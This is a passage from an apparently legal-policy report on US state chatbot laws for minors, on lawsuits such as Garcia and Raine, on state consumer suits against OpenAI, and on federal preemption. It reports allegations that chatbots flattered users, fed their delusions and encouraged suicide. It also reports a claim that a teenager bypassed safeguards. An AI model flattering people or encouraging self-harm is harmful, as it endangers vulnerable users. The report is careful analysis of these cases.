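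Under New York's Article 47, the company could argue that it designed the assistant to complete tasks, not to simulate a relationship. That argument is weaker if the company gave the assistant a personality to keep users coming back. Article 48 almost certainly covers the assistant, and Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) names ChatGPT as an example.

A homework tool with memory could also count as a companion in California. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before SB 243 became law, gives the example of a "study buddy" that supports students emotionally and encourages them to persist. It would be much easier to argue that a tool that only marks algebra falls outside the definition. Article 48 exempts a homework tool if it exists solely for research or technical assistance and can't respond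 on any other subject, so a tool that will also discuss a student's argument with a friend isn't exempt.

California exempts bots used only for customer service. New York does too, but only if the bot can't respond on other topics. A shop's bot that handles refunds but will also write a love poem on request could be exempt in California and covered in New York. Modern models are flexible, so many businesses will need to test whether their bots stay on topic.

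The fourth case is a character app that a small company builds on a larger developer's model. The small company is the operator under both of California's laws and under Article 48 because it makes the app available to users. The developer generally isn't responsible under these laws for a product it doesn't offer, although it would be for its own app. The frontier laws are nearly the reverse, since they apply to the developer and leave out most companies that build on its model.

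The small company can add instructions and filters, but it can't retrain a model it rents. If the developer replaces the model and the characters become more flattering or more willing to discuss self-harm, the small company has to deal with the consequences. From July, it will also need to assess a material change before offering the new version in California. The company would be wise to demand advance notice of updates in its contract.

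### Checking ages

Until New York writes detailed rules, Article 48 requires an age check that reasonably guards against circumvention. An operator can take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. The operator must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterward and can't use it for anything else, unless another law requires otherwise.

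California relies first on the user's device to determine age. An existing state law requires apps to request an age bracket from the operating system or app store. People may then not have to send documents to every chatbot company, but a child who borrows a parent's phone could appear to be an adult. A company can avoid checking ages in California if it applies the children's protections to everyone.

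OpenAI automatically moves users into ChatGPT for Teens if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. Even a small error rate in these estimates affects many people, and a system that flags fewer adults will usually miss more children. If a system wrongly flagged 2% of 10 million adults, 200,000 would have to prove their age or accept a chatbot meant for teenagers.

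The Legal 500 suggests that a company using a compliant age check may have a defence if a child gets around it, because Article 48 defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows is under 18. That seems fair, since no check is perfect, but a child who fools the check loses much of the law's protection.

### Free speech

Stieber (2026) reports in *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children* that Tech:NYC, a group that represents companies including Meta, argues that Article 48 is vague and may violate the First Amendment. Gluck also finds it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The law doesn't define flattery, sycophancy or personal opinions. If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot which of two essay openings is better, the answer "I prefer the second" may break the law, while "the second is clearer" is probably fine. Banning one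 of these answers and allowing the other seems unlikely to do much to keep children from mistaking a chatbot for a person, though legislators may reasonably worry about that.

Existing cases give both sides some support. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, despite the burden on adults. The Texas law concerned material that states could already keep from minors, so the ruling helps New York defend its rule on sexual content much more than its ban on flattery.

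Adam's Law may also be vulnerable because a federal appeals court, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), blocked part of an earlier California law that made companies assess and mitigate children's exposure to harmful material online. The state could answer that Adam's Law deals with harm from a product's design, though much of that harm comes through words. It could also cite a 2025 decision by a federal judge in Florida, who declined early in a wrongful-death case to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but that decision doesn't bind other courts.

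Rules requiring companies to notify users that they are talking to a machine should be the easiest to defend, because courts often let states require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. Bot Mutiny had found no court decision on Article 48 by 30 October. A court that objected to one of the article's 12 categories could strike down that category and leave the others in force.

### Teenagers who want help

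Many children already use chatbots for personal matters. Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* cites a 2026 report by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that supports the New York law. In that report, 57% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had sought information about their health or body, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with a chatbot. Some may have nobody else they are willing to ask, and others may put off telling an adult because the chatbot is always available and never seems shocked.

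Tech:NYC fears that companies will respond to the New York law by cutting minors off from tutoring, coding and career tools. The law doesn't require this, but blocking minors could be cheaper than building a version that avoids all 12 categories. California's approach creates a weaker incentive to block minors, since an operator that excludes children avoids most of Adam's Law.

New York's restriction on memory may make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a minor tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about suicide, and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are dangerous. Article 48 bars the chatbot from using health information that a minor gave it in an earlier session, and has no exception for emergencies. The chatbot might therefore have to treat Tuesday's question as ordinary curiosity, although Article 47 requires operators of companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts.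 New York should follow California, which avoids this conflict by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

California's time limits and parental notices also raise difficulties. Adam's Law doesn't specify what should happen if a distressed child reaches the two-hour limit mid-conversation. A careful company would keep crisis help available. The law also requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified of danger. This warning is honest, but a teenager who is afraid of a parent may say nothing as a result. The law does allow chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

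### The invented release

The hypothetical developer offers its chatbot directly to the public, so it is also an operator. A general chatbot that holds long conversations with 13-year-olds probably falls under both of California's laws, and Article 48 clearly covers it. If the developer has given the chatbot a friendly persona and a memory, it should assume Article 47 applies.

On 1 February 2027, the developer must have a suicide protocol running and published in California, along with the warning about suitability for minors. The section of Adam's Law on checking ages has no delayed start, so the developer should also be ready to request age brackets. SB 243's old duties towards known minors will apparently have lapsed, and their replacements will not take effect for another five months. The developer would be foolish to drop its safeguards in that gap, since a child injured then could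 still sue under general law.

New York will probably have the strictest state requirements on launch day. A user who enters an age of 13 can use a restricted version immediately, but one who claims to be 25 must pass another check before getting the full chatbot. The developer could skip the checks by giving everyone in New York the restricted version, but adults would then lose features such as memory of personal matters from earlier sessions. If New York postponed the law to 1 June, the developer would have four more months to build the checks and the restricted version.

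The developer must have California's time limits, notification settings and parental controls in place by 1 July, and its first independent audit is due by 1 January 2029. It must assess the risks to children only for new or substantially modified chatbots released on or after 1 July. If it replaced the model every few weeks after that date, it would need to assess those risks each time, although one assessment can cover several comparable chatbots.

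## Liability and consumer protection law after release

A family that blames a chatbot for a child's death can sue the company behind it without an AI statute, because companies already have general duties to take care, to keep defective products off the market and to tell customers the truth. Courts are now working out how those duties apply to chatbots. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict on a death linked to a chatbot. Most of the law so far comes from early rulings, which judges made before anyone had tested the evidence.

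### What an injured person must prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company, and that this caused a harm the law compensates. Under "strict" product liability, the plaintiff must prove that the thing was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, California created this rule so that manufacturers would bear the cost of injuries and have a reason to design safer goods.

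Whether a chatbot is a product is disputed. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court declined to hold a publisher liable after two people relied on its guide to wild mushrooms and became critically ill. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", and predicts that strict liability claims will fail if judges accept that description. Negligence claims could still proceed, because they don't require a product.

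A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Most chatbot cases are about design and warnings. Nobody at the company wrote the chatbot's harmful words, so plaintiffs look for the defect in the training, the instructions or the absence of a safeguard. They might point to a memory feature that deepens a lonely user's attachment, or to "sycophantic" training that rewards the model for agreeing with people. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. It could argue that memory makes a chatbot more useful, or that a chatbot that refused to discuss death would fail people who are grieving.

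### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become dependent on one character, that characters insisted they were real people, and that the app did not check users' ages.

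Most later cases cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. She did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death at issue.

Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The product claims could therefore rest on missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not on the characters' remarks about sex and suicide. She allowed the product claims to continue because, on the alleged facts, the harmful conversations could not have happened without the design defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this as a feature-by-feature approach,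 which lets plaintiffs proceed without proving that software in general is a product. The compromise is sensible, but her reasoning could erase the distinction between design and expression, since almost any harmful reply depends on some design choice.

On negligence, Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent suicide. Conway relied instead on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. If the allegations were true, releasing the app to the public was enough to create that duty. Garcia's complaint alleged that the defendants knew the risks, and that in 2021 Google, citing its safety and fairness policies, refused to release an earlier chatbot that the founders had built there.

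Conway also let Garcia pursue claims that the company failed to warn parents and deceived users about whether the characters were real. She allowed a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing by supplying specialised computing, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the terms were not available. In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* still described the company's settlements with five families as preliminary, so some of the families may have to compete with other creditors for payment from the company.

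### Raine and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Proving this would help them show that a safer design was practical.

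OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said Adam had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had violated OpenAI's terms of use by bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. No court has decided which account is right.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge could take over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). By 1 December there were 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases in the original request for coordination. Five of the eight involved deaths.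 Three of the people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, so laws protecting minors would not have covered them.

Four of these cases also rely on California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, because under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness. The word "deliberately" makes this argument difficult, since the plaintiffs may have to show that a person or company, and not just a model, had the necessary intent.

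Causation will probably be the hardest element to prove in most of these trials. Many things contribute to a suicide, and courts have traditionally treated it as a separate act that breaks the link to an earlier wrong, though with exceptions. The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, shows how plaintiffs try to establish that link. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say he had no history of mental illness and that his conversations moved from Stoicism to nihilism over three months. They also say he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them.

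A jury could find it plausible that the conversations changed him. But a discussion of Nietzsche is much closer to the "ideas" that Conway excluded than to a faulty product. The missing alert is probably the stronger basis for a claim, though the family would still have to persuade the jury that an alert would have reached them and saved him.

In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The two estates sued separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case continue alongside the mother's. The judge observed that the two deaths did not necessarily raise the same question of causation, but he did not rule on the cause of either.

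### When a user attacks someone else

A developer's duty is less clear when a user hurts a stranger. Families of people shot at Florida State University in April 2025 are suing OpenAI in federal court. One complaint alleges that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that the chatbot "failed to connect the dots" (WUSF, *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026)). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers available across the internet. It has since told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026)). The plaintiffs amended several suits, and OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026)).

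The suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, differ on their facts because OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account eight months earlier. The company closed the account without telling the police, and she opened a second one. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that investigators saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but public relations officials overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer called the allegation about its head of global affairs "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part.

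The plaintiffs want OpenAI to have a duty like a therapist's. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the comparison. The company has a point, because a therapist knows a few patients well, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom are writing violent fiction. A duty to report every violent conversation would send police to many innocent people's homes. But OpenAI's argument is weaker if its employees read a particular conversation and judged it dangerous, as may have happened here.

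### Defences that could end a case early

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum from liability for a member's defamatory post. A chatbot's reply is harder to describe as someone else's information because the developer's own model composes it. The defence would be stronger if the chatbot had only quoted a web page. National Law Review describes the defence as highly unlikely to succeed in the coordinated cases. Even social media companies have had trouble with this defence, although their users write the posts. A California judge allowed a claim over "infinite scroll" to continue because a feature can itself cause harm, even if it works by leading people to other users' content.

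Free speech is a more serious defence. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* notes that the company could cite many decisions dismissing claims that films, games or music had led someone to suicide or murder. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the company had compared chatbots to video games without explaining why words assembled by a model are expressive. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether an AI tool that judges content for itself is carrying out any human's expressive choice.

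*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account of the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. That criticism seems fair, because people read a chatbot's replies for their ideas, and a right to receive ideas doesn't obviously depend on who or what wrote them. An appeals court might well have reached a different conclusion, but the case settled first. Still, recognising the output as speech would not defeat every claim, since the Constitution doesn't protect fraud and an age check doesn't convey a message. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope.

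A company can also argue that the user misused the product, but this is generally a defence only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. Teenagers have lied about their ages online for decades, and developers routinely test for users who disguise dangerous requests as fiction, so both would be foreseeable. A jury might still reduce the damages if it finds that the user was partly at fault.

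Terms of service give a developer limited protection. They may require private arbitration or cap damages, but minors can usually cancel contracts they have agreed to, as Garcia did on her son's behalf. In California, a manufacturer generally can't use a contract to escape strict liability for a consumer's physical injuries. The people shot in Tumbler Ridge did not agree to OpenAI's terms with respect to the shooting, and a state enforcing its own laws is not a party to those terms.

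### Deception and unfairness

A consumer protection case can be brought without proving what caused a death. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. A company could therefore act unfairly without saying anything false.

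Suppose the hypothetical developer advertises that child psychologists test every version of its chatbot. The claim is true when the chatbot launches on 1 February 2027. Five weeks later, the developer replaces the model without consulting the psychologists and leaves the advertisement up. Parents would probably care about this, so the claim has become deceptive even if no child is hurt. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to create the same risk. Breaking a promise about future conduct is not always deceptive, but the developer may be liable if it never intended to keep the promise or kept advertising it after breaking it.

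The FTC applied this reasoning to DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that it did without evidence. The commission usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5, so it often seeks an order first. Each violation of that order can carry a penalty of more than $50,000.

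Every state has a law against deceptive business practices. Many of these laws let attorneys general seek penalties for a first violation, and many also let consumers sue. An attorney general can often win by proving that the advertising was likely to mislead, whereas a bereaved parent who sues may have to show that the advertising contributed to the loss.

### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in the Florida State shooting. OpenAI denies that its products are connected to the allegations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

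On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The complaints share long identical passages. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly for children. The states cite advice that encouraged delusions, violence or suicide, and they accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa also makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

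The states allege that OpenAI's deceptions include broken promises, such as a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. This claim may be hard to pursue under consumer law, since few parents would have chosen ChatGPT because of a computing budget. The age rating of 12+ or 13+ that OpenAI gave its app supports a stronger claim, because parents rely on such ratings when deciding what a child may download.

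The states also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety. Courts disagree about whether it covers products. In 2021, for instance, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought the lower court had extended public nuisance law too far.

The remedies could reach well beyond advertising. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. A single state judge who granted this could constrain OpenAI's future releases everywhere. A judge seems unlikely to go so far in a consumer protection case, and there is no agreed test for such alignment. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition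 of advocacy groups filed an even more ambitious suit on 12 November, seeking to halt further development at five leading companies.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded to the eight states by pointing to the company's age-specific protections. He said that no system is perfect and that OpenAI would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI also offered to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry.

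| Case | Main allegation | What a court has decided about liability | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, October 2024 | Character.AI's design led to a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims could proceed if the alleged facts were true | Settlement agreed in January 2026; company in bankruptcy |
| *Raine*, August 2025 | ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's carelessness led to a 16-year-old's suicide | Nothing yet | One of 33 coordinated cases |
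| Florida State shooting, from 2026 | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and missed signs of an attack | No reported ruling | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Tumbler Ridge, from April 2026 | OpenAI failed to report a dangerous user | No reported ruling | OpenAI disputes any duty to warn |
| Florida, June 2026 | Concerns similar to those of the eight states | No reported ruling | Pending |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI misled the public about safety and endangered residents | No reported ruling | Pending in eight state courts |

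### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC has been slower than the states. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they make money from engagement, and how they enforce age limits. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

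The commission does not appear to have published findings from the chatbot study or brought a case based on it. A similar study of social media and video companies took almost four years, beginning in December 2020 and leading to a report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029, by which time the products it described would have been replaced. The companies' answers could still help the commission's lawyers with a later case.

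In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" output and at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The letter was only a warning, but it makes it much harder for those companies to argue later that they could not have foreseen such harm.

### Does the prospect of a lawsuit make developers careful?

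In theory, a company that must pay for the injuries it causes will spend money to prevent them. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI published a list of planned improvements to its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in autumn 2025, about a year after Garcia's suit. Publicity and the threat of legislation probably also contributed. In both cases, though, the company changed a product that millions of people were already using. There is much less evidence that liability has delayed or improved a chatbot before launch, partly because outsiders rarely learn when a company decides against a launch.

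The theory also assumes that victims sue and win. Suppose that launching a week early would save the hypothetical developer about $3.8 million in revenue, as estimated earlier, but cause two extra serious injuries worth $10 million each. The developer ought to wait, because $20 million of harm far exceeds the revenue saved. But if only one victim in ten can prove causation, it should expect to pay only $2 million. If it pays five years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, that is worth about $1.2 million today. On these invented figures, launching early is profitable. Punitive damages could change the result, but juries award them only for particularly bad conduct.

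Garcia waited 15 months for a settlement, and the Raines have already waited as long without a verdict. Courts can move faster when someone is in immediate danger. In April 2026, a woman who feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her asked a San Francisco judge for help, and in less than one business day the judge ordered that his account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. An order about one account is much simpler than a trial about how OpenAI trained a model.

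Settlements compensate families sooner, but they leave other developers unsure what the law requires. A settlement can still change a product. In August 2026, about 16 years after Instagram's launch, Meta agreed to major changes to the app for young users (Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*).

Private suits are least effective against small harms to many people. If a chatbot's poor tax advice cost each of 10 million users $5, the total would be $50 million, but hardly any of them would hire a lawyer. A class action might work if everyone received the same bad advice, which is unlikely when each conversation is different. Attorneys general can partly address this problem by seeking penalties without proving each person's loss. Loss of critical thinking, which the eight states also mention, would be even harder to measure.

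Liability is a weaker deterrent against very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company that is already failing may have little reason to fear another lawsuit. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month before its bankruptcy. It blamed legal expenses as well as the price of computing and talent.

The best argument for liability is that nobody has to list the risks in advance. Garcia sued more than a year before California's and New York's first companion chatbot laws took effect. While engineers and legislators were concentrating on weapons and cyberattacks, families were already describing dependence and delusion in complaints, which then influenced legislation, including Adam's Law. Negligence still requires a risk that the company could have foreseen, so the first person hurt in a completely new way may lose, but a general duty covers later victims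 without waiting for a legislature. Liability seems a useful backstop for ordinary chatbot harms, but it would be reckless to rely on it alone for harms too large for any company to pay for.

### Records for the invented release

A lawsuit over the hypothetical chatbot might depend on what the developer knew on 1 February 2027 but not come to trial until 2030. By then the original model may no longer exist and its engineers may work elsewhere. The developer's lawyers would want a dated copy of the released system, including the model, instructions and filters, and a log of every later change. Without these, nobody could reliably work out why the chatbot answered a 13-year-old as it did on a given day.

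They would also want the results of tests that resemble real use. The tests should include long conversations, because a developer learns little from a single question about suicide about how the chatbot would respond to a teenager who has talked to it every night for three months. If the developer considered a safer design and rejected it, the file should record why, since a jury may have to weigh the risks of the chosen design against its benefits. The developer needs evidence for each public safety claim on launch day, and someone should be responsible for withdrawing any claim that an update makes untrue.

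The company should decide before launch who reviews a conversation that suggests violence or suicide, and who can contact a parent or the police. It should record each decision and the reasons for it. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the two sides disagree about who took part in such a decision, and a clear record made at the time might have settled that.

These records can hurt the developer as well as help it. A tester's warning that a manager ignored would be among the plaintiff's best evidence. Employees can still testify even if executives decide it is safer to write less down, and destroying evidence once a lawsuit is likely can bring severe penalties. A company with records of its warnings and of what it did about them is in a much better position than one relying on memory.

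Keeping every record is also a poor solution, because children's conversations are extremely private and New York's rule on deleting age-check data still applies. The developer could keep its test results and version history for years, delete most ordinary chats on a published schedule, and suspend deletion for the relevant accounts as soon as it learns of a serious injury.

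## Whether federal law can displace the state rules

Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI have said they prefer uniform federal rules to separate state laws, and President Trump agrees. Republicans in Congress have tried to suspend state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump told four federal agencies to challenge or discourage them. A year later, no court appears to have struck down any of the frontier or chatbot laws described so far.

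### What preemption requires

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can write it into a statute, as it did when it deregulated airlines and barred states from controlling their prices, routes and services. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* cites this example and the Clean Air Act, which restricts states' emissions rules for new cars unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver.

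Even if a federal statute doesn't mention state law, courts can find that it implicitly preempts a state rule. They do so if nobody could obey both laws, if the state rule obstructs Congress's goals, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state rules. A federal regulation can also displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it.

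An executive order can't displace state AI laws by itself, because it directs federal officials, not state legislators. MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* quotes Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, as saying that without Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws. That is slightly too strong, since the Justice Department can sue on the ground that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, though not merely because the president dislikes the law.

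### The order of December 2025

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress passes one, Trump wants officials to act against the most onerous state laws.

President Trump first told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo listed three arguments the task force could make against a state law: that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise illegal. By March, the task force had filed no lawsuits, partly because the Commerce Department was supposed to identify targets first (Mondaq, *March 2026*, 2026).

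On 9 April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and healthcare, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it exempts efforts to increase diversity (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). This argument does not involve preemption, and it would not work against a law that requires a safety report.

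A magistrate judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law on 27 April, but Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that both sides had asked for the delay. Colorado then repealed and replaced the law, apparently before any court had ruled on whether the original was constitutional. The lawsuit may have contributed to the repeal, though legislators were already working on changes.

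In August, the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban. The department's other AI task force has a different job from Bondi's. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement.

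Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March, to publish a list of onerous state laws. The department had not published one when Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365’s Impact On AI Regulation* (2026) reviewed progress later that month, and it appears not to have done so since. The delay has held up other parts of the plan.

Under one of those parts, states on the list were to lose certain funds from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. About $21 billion, half of the programme, was at stake nationally, but the department had not published the conditions by late March either. Trump also told agencies to consider whether other grants could depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

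According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Constitution requires that such conditions relate to the purpose of the funding and not be so coercive that a state has no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed drinking before 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it rejected a threat to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money. Broadband grants matter much less to a state's budget than Medicaid, so coercion may be hard to prove. The government would have more trouble showing that a rule about reporting AI incidents is related to the purpose of broadband funding. It would also have to show that Congress allowed officials to add the condition.

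Trump had asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July, nearly four months late, after its commissioners approved it for comment by 2 votes to 0. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. The commission took comments until 31 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

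Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds no meaningful preemption argument in the proposal. The ban on deception covers what a company claims about its chatbot, so a company that follows a state's rule and clearly tells its customers so can obey both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says that an FTC policy statement would not preempt state law. California's SB 53 does not require a model to change any answer, so it would remain in force even if the preemption theory succeeded.

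Under the order, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. This provision is the most relevant to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because a valid FCC regulation could directly displace conflicting disclosure rules. But the FCC's deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list, and the commission had not begun by late March. It may also lack the power to set such a standard. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the commission regulates telecommunications, whereas AI looks more like an "information service", which it generally can't regulate. Its chairman has suggested using a statute that bars states from prohibiting telecommunications services, but requiring an AI company to publish a safety report doesn't prohibit any such service.

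The administration may have had more influence through informal pressure. In February, the White House sent a one-page memo opposing a Utah bill that would have required safety and child protection plans from large frontier developers. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) reports that the memo called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reasons. Utah has not joined the three states with frontier laws. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, had already said that a national framework should come from Congress and that states should be free to protect people until then.

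### Attempts in Congress

Congress could displace the state rules, which the president can't do, but so far it has refused. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulation from a large budget bill. An attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill also failed.

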